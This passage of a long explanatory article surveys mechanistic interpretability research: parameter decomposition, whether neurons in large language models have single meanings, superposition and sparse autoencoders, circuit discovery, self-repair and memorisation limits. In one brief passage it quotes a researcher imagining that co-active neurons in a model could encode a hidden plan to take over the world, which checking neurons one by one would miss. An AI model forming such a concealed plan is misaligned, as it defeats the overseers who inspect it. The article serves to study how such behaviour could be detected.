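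They compared the methods on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. An AI judge saw four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with the adversarial one. Adding their local training signal to the adversarial method narrowed the gap but did not close it.

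This is a serious result for a method meant to scale, although it comes from a rival group's training runs on a single matrix. The two methods also have different aims. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components are easier to label but may be less faithful to the original weights. Their method did recover components for several known steps in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name, without using any information about that circuit in training.

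A reader of Goodfire's announcement raised a different concern, that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens. The researchers replied that the method can find parts that are almost always active, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens. But they agreed that it would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

### The cost of larger models

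The adversarial version replaces the small networks that predicted causal importance with one large transformer. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It was trained on 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, twice as many as training the original. This excludes the repeated runs of the altered model for the random and adversarial tests.

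The researchers advise making this importance network wider than the model and between half and twice as deep, so its size would grow roughly in proportion to the model's. At the same ratio, a model with 32 billion parameters would need an importance network with about 260 billion. Deeper models may also need longer adversarial searches, and each new model needs trial runs to find good settings. The researchers nonetheless called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about in their announcement. Cao and colleagues consider the approach hard to scale, and their own largest test covered only one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

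The researchers expect that decomposing a model using only a certain kind of text, such as computer code, would take much less compute, but it would find only the subcomponents that matter for that kind of text.

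## Neurons in language models with billions of parameters

Splitting up a model's parameters takes a lot of computation, but every network is already divided into neurons. If each neuron in a language model had one recognisable job, researchers could describe the model neuron by neuron without decomposing it first. OpenAI tried this on a whole model in 2023, with discouraging results. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who worked on that study and has since joined Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large models do have one main job.

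### The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron. According to EleutherAI, an open research group, the researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing.

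The explanations scored above 0.7 for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation that an explanation accounts for, so explanations scoring just above 0.7 still missed about half of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, such results strengthened the belief that models represent unrelated ideas with the same neuron.

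Researchers had already found neurons in image classifiers that respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, found many neurons in Google's InceptionV1 surprisingly easy to understand. But one neuron, which the essay made famous, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in another classifier, ResNet50, one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

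### How five features can fit into two numbers

An experiment from 2022 suggested why networks might mix concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list. With five features x, each between 0 and 1, and two numbers in the middle, the network computes

middle = W × x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ × middle + b)

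W gives each feature a direction in the plane formed by the two middle numbers. Wᵀ, the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, uses those directions to read the features back.

When all five features were usually present, the trained network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

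Neighbouring corners are 72° apart. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each entry of b is −0.447. If one feature is 1 and the others are 0, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are 1.447 × cos 72° − 0.447 = 0, and the remaining two are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. Two numbers can therefore represent any one of the five features without error.

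Mistakes happen when features coincide. If two features that are not neighbours are both 1, their outputs are both 0, while the absent feature between them gets 0.447. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8% of cases, compared with about 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time. Overlap is therefore worthwhile for rare features but not for common ones.

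This is superposition, and each of the two middle numbers is polysemantic because it helps to store at least four features. But superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons in a real network, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "cat" by the activations (0.7, 0.7) and "car" by (0.7, −0.7). It has as many neurons as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Yet the first neuron responds equally to cats and cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons to this freedom to represent features along directions that don't match single neurons, though it accepts that nonlinear functions give networks some reason to align features with neurons.

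A neuron can also look mixed because the observer lacks the right concept. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagined a neuron whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but to someone who had never heard of it, the neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers should look for directions in the space of activations instead of studying single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions. It computes

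features = ReLU(E × activations + c)

reconstruction = D × features + d

and training minimises

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the features.

There can be many more features than activations. The last term keeps most features at zero on any one input, and the researchers choose its strength, λ. For the pentagon, a good autoencoder would have five features, one for each corner.

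Autoencoders worked well at first. In a small model with 512 neurons, Anthropic's researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God. In 2024, an essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported "very significant progress" on superposition, which its author had considered the field's most important problem a year earlier. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied autoencoders to the early layers of the network with the cat-and-car neuron. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed detectors for curves that no single neuron seemed to detect.

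By 2025, expectations had fallen. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* lists several reasons. Different teams got different features from the same model. Features were also vaguer than their labels, so one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods in practical tasks such as detecting lies. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, notes that they did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods can detect and control concepts in language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) later reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among the features.

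These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against superposition, because a network could store overlapping features that autoencoders recover poorly. But the failures removed one of the main practical reasons to prefer autoencoder features to neurons.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues (as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*) that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributes some of the apparent mixing of concepts to poor tools and poor explanations, and most of the rest to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one concept and branches out to related ones during training. In one language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which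 doesn't contain "iy".

The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese trade press, explains why earlier researchers could have missed this. They had used a procedure that gradually changes an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur, whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the way real images activate the network. The team also found that round shapes lower the neuron's activation.

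The new description fits much more than cats and cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are better evidence for the description than its fit to the original examples, because a description that was too loose would not exclude anything. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

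Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Leiphone, the team cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. The ten neurons were still easy to interpret, but each was less specialized. One replaced ten narrower detectors for curves at different angles. Features from an autoencoder, by contrast, responded to a range of images several times as broad as the range for the original neurons.

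The squeezed layer is evidence that networks can respond to a shortage of neurons by generalising. It is weaker evidence that they never use superposition, because networks in the toy experiment overlapped features only when the features were rare, and curves are among the most common features of images. The finding about autoencoders also needs to be reconciled with *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which found the opposite for some neurons in the same network.

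### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. Its neurons can activate negatively as well as positively, and the audit counts each direction, or pole, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Based on its published dimensions, the model has about 1.64 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would not yet be understood. Cammarata found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3, and planned to give more detail in a companion paper.

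The essay describes a neuron in a frontier language model that can pass as having one job even though its responses look unrelated. The neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to long strings of random-looking characters in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a code that writes any data with 64 ordinary characters. In Base64, "price" becomes "cHJpY2U=", and any lower-case word beginning with "pr" begins with "cHJ" if it comes at the start of the coded text. Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

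### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Most of the apparent increase in the share of neurons researchers understood, from 1.7% to 90% in three years, must come from better tools and a different test. Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the same model used in the 2023 study, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. Sampling error could shift that result by only about four percentage points either way.

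To see how much the test matters, suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "price", 2 on "press", 1 on "prize", 1 on "proud" and 0 on four words that don't start with "pr". The explanation "words starting with pr" is exactly right about when the neuron is active, but someone who knows only this would predict the same activation for all four "pr" words. The correlation between this prediction and the real activations is 0.55, so the prediction accounts for 30% of the variation. The neuron would fall below the 0.7 threshold in the 2023 study, even though it plainly has a single function.

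The same explanation would pass the test Korznikov and colleagues used on their sparse transformer, because that test checks only whether a neuron is active on an example, not how strongly.

| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Explanation predicts how active the neuron is on each token | 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL score above 0.7 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Explanation predicts whether the neuron is active | 61% of answers right for an ordinary small model, against 50% for guessing |
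| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B |

The audit's results also depend on counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If a neuron's positive activations indicate cooking and its negative ones indicate capital cities, the audit can record a single role for each pole, while a test of whole neurons would record two roles for the neuron.

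Although a test based on prediction can be too strict, asking whether a neuron's responses have a common theme can be too lenient, because a person or an AI model can connect almost any two things with enough imagination. IBTimes UK reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda found the work interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *NeuronScope* (2026), published nine months before the essay, had described polysemantic neurons as widespread. Its method sorts each neuron's responses into clusters with distinct meanings, then explains each cluster separately.

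Cammarata answers part of this objection in the essay by suggesting that a neuron that means two or three things be counted as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar. This may be true, but it makes the dispute partly about how to count. The "do it yourself" neuron has one job if its training history counts, and two if the test is whether someone who knows only about "iy" can predict its activations. Running the 2023 test on Qwen3-32B with today's explainer models would show how much of the difference remains under the same standard.

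thezvi reached a similar verdict, calling the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and warned that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison. Chris Potts of Stanford was harsher, saying that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, as *Media Monitor* (2026) relates from a report in MIT Technology Review.

Other recent work supports the narrower claim that neurons are useful units to study. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) states that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input.

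Even if nearly every neuron represents one concept, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Each layer of Qwen3-32B reads from a shared list of 5,120 activations and adds its results to the same list. The model has 320 neurons for every entry in the list. If most of those neurons represent different concepts, the list has to carry far more concepts than it has entries, as in the toy network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published a month after the essay, still names superposition as one cause of polysemantic neurons.

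### From a neuron's label to what it does

A label describes what a neuron responds to, but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. In an experiment in Goodfire's essay, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle that requires knowing that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model's probability for "Scar" fell to 24%, and it answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 91%.

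Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts that this group matters but asks how much of it is necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. Goodfire did not report how it chose the group's size or how parts of the group behave. Yavuz could not fit Qwen3-32B into the available memory, so the study uses models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and does not test Goodfire's neurons.

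In the smallest of these models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that affected the model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the lead. The activations are nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by only 0.12. The model depends on this signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about the particular city.

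Yavuz then gave three models two-step questions like the riddle. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the first step's answer ("Simba" in this example) to the correct one. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. On the *Lion King* question, one model needed only four of the 12 replacements, and the other two needed seven and eight.

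With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 possible subsets. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model had been less confident in the right answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 85–92% even though they contained nothing about Simba. A group of neurons can therefore have a sensible label and a large effect without being the mechanism that produces the answer.

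A label also leaves out a lot of detail. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 10,240 weights on its inputs and 5,120 on its outputs, and a label of a few words cannot specify them all. ARC's formulas for the five neurons in its 432-parameter network were approximate too, but someone could use them to calculate those neurons' activations at the next step, which nobody can do with a list of labels for Qwen3-32B.

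Neurons also act in combination. In *Hindustan Times*, Nanda gave the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, so checking each neuron separately could easily miss such a plan. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person could label almost every neuron and still leave almost all of the computation unexplained.

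Cammarata responds that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours can be doing, so understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. Larger models should also help, because their neurons are more specialised. Cammarata suggests that this could be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea "highly speculative". Researchers can use the connections between neurons to check labels against each other, but the published examples do not yet show that anyone can predict a large model's behaviour from its labelled neurons.

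Neurons also account for only about 25 billion of Qwen3-32B's parameters. Most of the rest are in its attention layers, which have no comparable units to label. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers layers of neurons fairly tractable already but expects attention to need a different tool, parameter decomposition, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

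## Technical reasons why understanding does not scale

The networks that researchers have failed to explain range from 432 parameters to more than 30 billion, so a single obstacle is unlikely to account for all the failures. Researchers have proposed several obstacles, and each affects some of these networks much more than others.

### Too many cases and too much error

ARC could not explain its 432-parameter network case by case, as it had the 10-parameter one, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. Some larger networks can be described without going through each case. A few waves describe the whole 512-neuron layer of the modular addition network, and a few statistics replace the separate cases in the random networks of ARC's contest, which have up to 16,384 neurons. Exponential growth therefore prevents an explanation only when nobody can find a description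 that covers many cases at once, as with 11 of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network.

Such descriptions are usually approximate, so their errors can build up from layer to layer. In a model with 64 layers, such as Qwen3-32B, errors of 1% per layer would add up to 64% if they were all in the same direction, but to only about 8% if they were random and mostly cancelled.

Compact proofs have to allow for errors accumulating, which is why their guarantees weaken so quickly. In trained networks, errors often seem to cancel instead. For example, the modular addition network did better when researchers removed everything except its five main frequencies from the scores. But cancellation isn't guaranteed. In the 67-million-parameter language model, removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents did moderate damage, while a deliberate search found combinations that ruined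 the predictions. Accumulating error is therefore a much bigger problem for proving a guarantee than for getting a good estimate on typical inputs.

### More than one explanation

A network can also contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

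| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. Part 1 gives the same output on its own, and so do parts 2 and 4 on their own. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 match the full network on every input, so testing outputs cannot identify one of them as the real circuit.

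Researchers can find a circuit and then work out what it does, or propose an algorithm and then look for the parts of the network that carry it out. Sun and Toneva report that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither approach leads to a unique answer, since the first can yield several algorithms for one circuit and the second several circuits for one algorithm. Several of the larger cases have this problem. Drori's pruning runs found different circuits for the same pronoun task, and repeated decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model produced different subcomponents.

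Networks that behave identically may work in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each network had six hidden units and, by the usual formula, between 150 and 200 parameters. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the units that carry the answer, He and colleagues ran each network on two different sequences, then replaced some units' activations on the first with the same units' activations on the second. If those units carry the answer, the network should continue as though it had been given the second sequence. The networks are small enough to test every set of units. He and colleagues defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this replacement worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size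 of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

Part of this variation comes from the 90% threshold. During the training of one network, the success rate of its best set of three units rose past 90%, so its circuit size fell from four to three even though its accuracy stayed at 100%. The results suggest that an explanation of one network may not carry over to another trained on the same task, in which case researchers would have to start again with each new model. They do not show that any single network has several explanations, because they compare different networks.

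He and colleagues are more optimistic about narrower claims. They tested 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them with a controlled risk of error. One example is the claim that a set of at most two attention heads carries the answer. Finding one set that works is enough to prove such a claim. Proving that no smaller set would work takes more experiments, because each smaller set has to fail. Ruling out every individual head in a model took about 1,000 experiments, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

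Non-uniqueness is therefore mainly a problem for people who want a single correct explanation of a network. It matters less for ARC's standards, which any explanation meets if it gives a good enough estimate.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even when good circuits exist, they may take too long to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any algorithm could avoid searching through so many sets in networks made of ordinary layers of neurons.

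One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the full network on one particular input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on all inputs. It also remains hard if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

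The toy network with six parts shows how a simple method can fail. Suppose someone removes one part at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the output unchanged. They can remove part 6, but after that, removing any single part changes the output. The method stops with five parts. Part 1 alone would be enough, but the other four can only be removed in pairs.

An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Imagine removing the network's neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network works and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it does not need. Adolfi and colleagues think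 that widely used circuit-finding methods often solve this easier problem, which would help explain why their results can be larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

These worst-case theorems mean that no efficient method is likely to work for every possible network, including those designed to be difficult, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard ones. Training even a very small network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people train huge ones every day. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. They also proved that the single-input version can be translated into a well-studied logic problem that existing software often handles well in practice.

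Hadad and colleagues took a related approach for small image classifiers. They joined a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close over a whole range of inputs. Circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes to those inputs. The software let the researchers find circuits without this weakness, but only for models far smaller than a modern language model.

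The theorems also cannot explain why ARC got stuck on its 432-parameter network. The network's 16 neurons form only 65,536 sets, and a computer could test them all quickly. But Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so the search would probably show that the smallest good circuit is nearly the whole network, and someone would still have to explain what it does.

### Parts that make up for missing ones

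Removing part of a language model often does less harm than one would expect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by replacing an attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, then comparing the drop in the right answer's score with the amount the head had directly added to that score. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

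Researchers have found self-repair, in which a model compensates for a disabled attention head, in models of several sizes and families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model's prediction improved after they disabled a helpful head. Researchers who judge a head by the damage its removal causes can therefore badly underestimate its contribution.

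Some self-repair happens without any other part taking over the missing part's job. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes this size smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If r is the size before the removal divided by the size after it, then

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in the head's contribution.

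Suppose the right answer's score is 10, the head's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0, and the scaling factor r is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of the −0.5 expected without rescaling. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost 40% of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

Another cause of self-repair is reduced suppression. Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in that circuit to two heads that lower a name's score when earlier heads have already predicted it. Disabling three of the earlier heads left these two with less to suppress, which partly restored the score.

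Removing several parts at once can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million groups of three. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking whether a behaviour survives every such removal is hard in general but feasible when the set of suspected parts is small. Researchers therefore need a good idea of where the backups are before they start removing parts.

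Self-repair hasn't been a major problem in the smallest networks. ARC's recurrent networks have no rescaling step, and the one with 432 parameters seems to have few spare neurons to act as backups. Even if self-repair occurred, it would not distort an estimate deduced from the weights, because such an estimate does not depend on removing parts.

### How much a network can memorise

A complete explanation of a network that has stored billions of unrelated facts cannot be short. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much GPT-style transformers can store by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. One token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If a trained model gave every correct token a probability of one half, someone with access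 to the model could encode the sequence in 64 bits. The model would then have memorised the other 640 bits.

As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage for each weight only slightly increased what the model could memorise. Morris and colleagues regard these figures as lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

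Other experiments have given smaller figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 when a different family of transformers memorised random labels. For a model with 32 billion parameters, these rates imply very different capacities:

| What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 32 billion parameters |
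|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14.4 gigabytes |
| Made-up facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 8 gigabytes |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 3.1 gigabytes |

English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 14.4 gigabytes would equal the information in more than 200,000 novels. The 14.4-gigabyte figure is a large extrapolation, because the largest networks in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments had only about 20 million parameters.

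The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also an estimate of capacity, and what a language model actually contains may be quite different. Real text has patterns, and a model that learns a general rule does not need to store every example of it. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then increasingly replace those memorised passages with general patterns. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At that rate, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the text. Most of what such a model can do with its training text must therefore come from compression or generalisation.

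Nobody knows how much of what a large model stores is arbitrary facts. But even if much of it is, people may not need to read every fact to understand the model. If a layer works as a lookup table, a short explanation of how the lookup works, with the facts listed in an appendix, could be enough for many purposes.

The amount of information stored in ARC's network can't be the main obstacle to understanding it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its 432 parameters could hold about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is only enough for a sentence or two of plain text.

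### A small network that had not learned the rule

Memorisation can still prevent a satisfying explanation of a fairly small network. In 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT challenged other researchers to work out the rule he had used to train a one-layer transformer. Like the modular addition network, it read two numbers from 0 to 112. It always answered 0 or 1, so its behaviour on all 12,769 pairs can be drawn as a black-and-white picture. It answered 98.6% of the pairs correctly.

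Two researchers spent about 24 working hours on the basic solution. The network hardly used attention to tell pairs apart, and it was still right for 92.7% of pairs when they fixed its attention weights at their averages. This simplified network added values for the two numbers to get two totals, then answered 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. Four lists of 114 values were enough to reproduce at least 91.5% of the picture. The researchers also swapped activations that their explanation treated as equivalent, a form of causal scrubbing, and the full network kept about 94% of its performance.

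They did not find Casper's rule, and they argued that the network had not learned it either. They thought the network had stored a compressed version of the picture and filled in the gaps between its training examples. If they were right, nobody could recover the rule from the weights alone. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. He still considered the missing rule a limitation, and he wanted to know why the network's mistakes were concentrated near the curved edges in the picture.

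This network and the one trained on modular addition were both small transformers given the same inputs. The modular addition network had learned an algorithm that a few equations can describe, while the best explanation of this one consisted of several hundred numbers. Researchers who choose tasks with elegant solutions may therefore overestimate how easy trained networks are to explain.

### Whether larger networks are easier to read

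Some evidence suggests that larger networks can be easier to understand. Cammarata's audit found clearer roles for neurons in larger language models, and neurons in wider modular addition networks fit a single wave better. He and colleagues also found that circuits did not grow steadily with model size. In three models of one family, recalling a country's capital took three attention heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion.

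Sun and Toneva also tested their idea of studying a small model in place of a large one. They made altered versions of language models by changing parts that earlier studies had found irrelevant to choosing a name. If two models use the same algorithm, one model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own altered versions. By this test, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.73 or higher within each of the two families they studied and 0.13 between them.

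But the test relied on circuits other researchers had already found, so it does not yet save anyone the work of analysing the large model. Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that circuits in larger models need more components even when the algorithm stays the same. Someone might therefore learn the algorithm from the small model but still have to work out how the larger one implements it.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for understanding a network: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Neurons that are easier to interpret would help with the first two steps. But Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers, since some representations seem to extend over several layers. Large models also have many more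 interactions to test, even if each part is clear.

A theory of how networks learn could reduce the need to study every part. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect such a theory to resemble physics and to predict overall properties of training, activations and final weights. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ARC's estimates for random networks similarly treat many weights collectively. For trained networks, a theory might predict which relationships training creates between neurons, which is the "advice" that ARC's algorithm lacks.

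Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or specially designed cases, so it may help less with ARC's 432-parameter network than with a large language model. They also want it to describe average behaviour and leave out detail. Such a theory could explain most of a model's weights but miss a rare mechanism that only a few of them implement.

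## Whether money, careers and choice of goal hold the field back

Few people work on slightly complex networks, so these could remain unexplained even if the problem is solvable. ARC attributes this neglect partly to confusion about what counts as an explanation, and does not blame a shortage of money.

ARC has offered a clear definition of the goal, yet nobody has publicly met its 432-parameter challenge. This suggests that confusion about the goal is not the main cause. Money and careers may still matter, because researchers with a clear definition still need funding, and the result is no easier to publish.

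### Going deep on small examples

Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2021, when the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for interpretability research. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he wrote that the main problem was that researchers almost never had a good understanding of what was going on in a network of any size, rather than that good methods scaled badly. He therefore recommended studying tiny pieces in great detail and mostly not worrying about scale. He thought computers could probably repeat the human steps later, efficiently enough for even the largest models.

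Christiano's example was a group of neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. Setting them to zero lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written algorithm recovered half of that loss. Christiano found this exciting but wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. Removing neurons can do so much damage that even a crude substitute might recover half of it. The researchers could have done better with more time, since their algorithm worked only in grayscale while the classifier used colour.

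Christiano recommended "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for newcomers, but feared that such work would be hard and "not adequately appreciated". He also feared that researchers would move to larger models too soon. As models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder, so someone who studies only the most interpretable parts would see steady progress.

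Christiano now leads ARC (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), so these comments and ARC's post are not independent opinions. But in the 2021 comments, Christiano does describe what would change his advice. If researchers had many examples of small circuits they understood, and the work was neither getting easier nor teaching them anything general, he would tell them to focus on scale instead.

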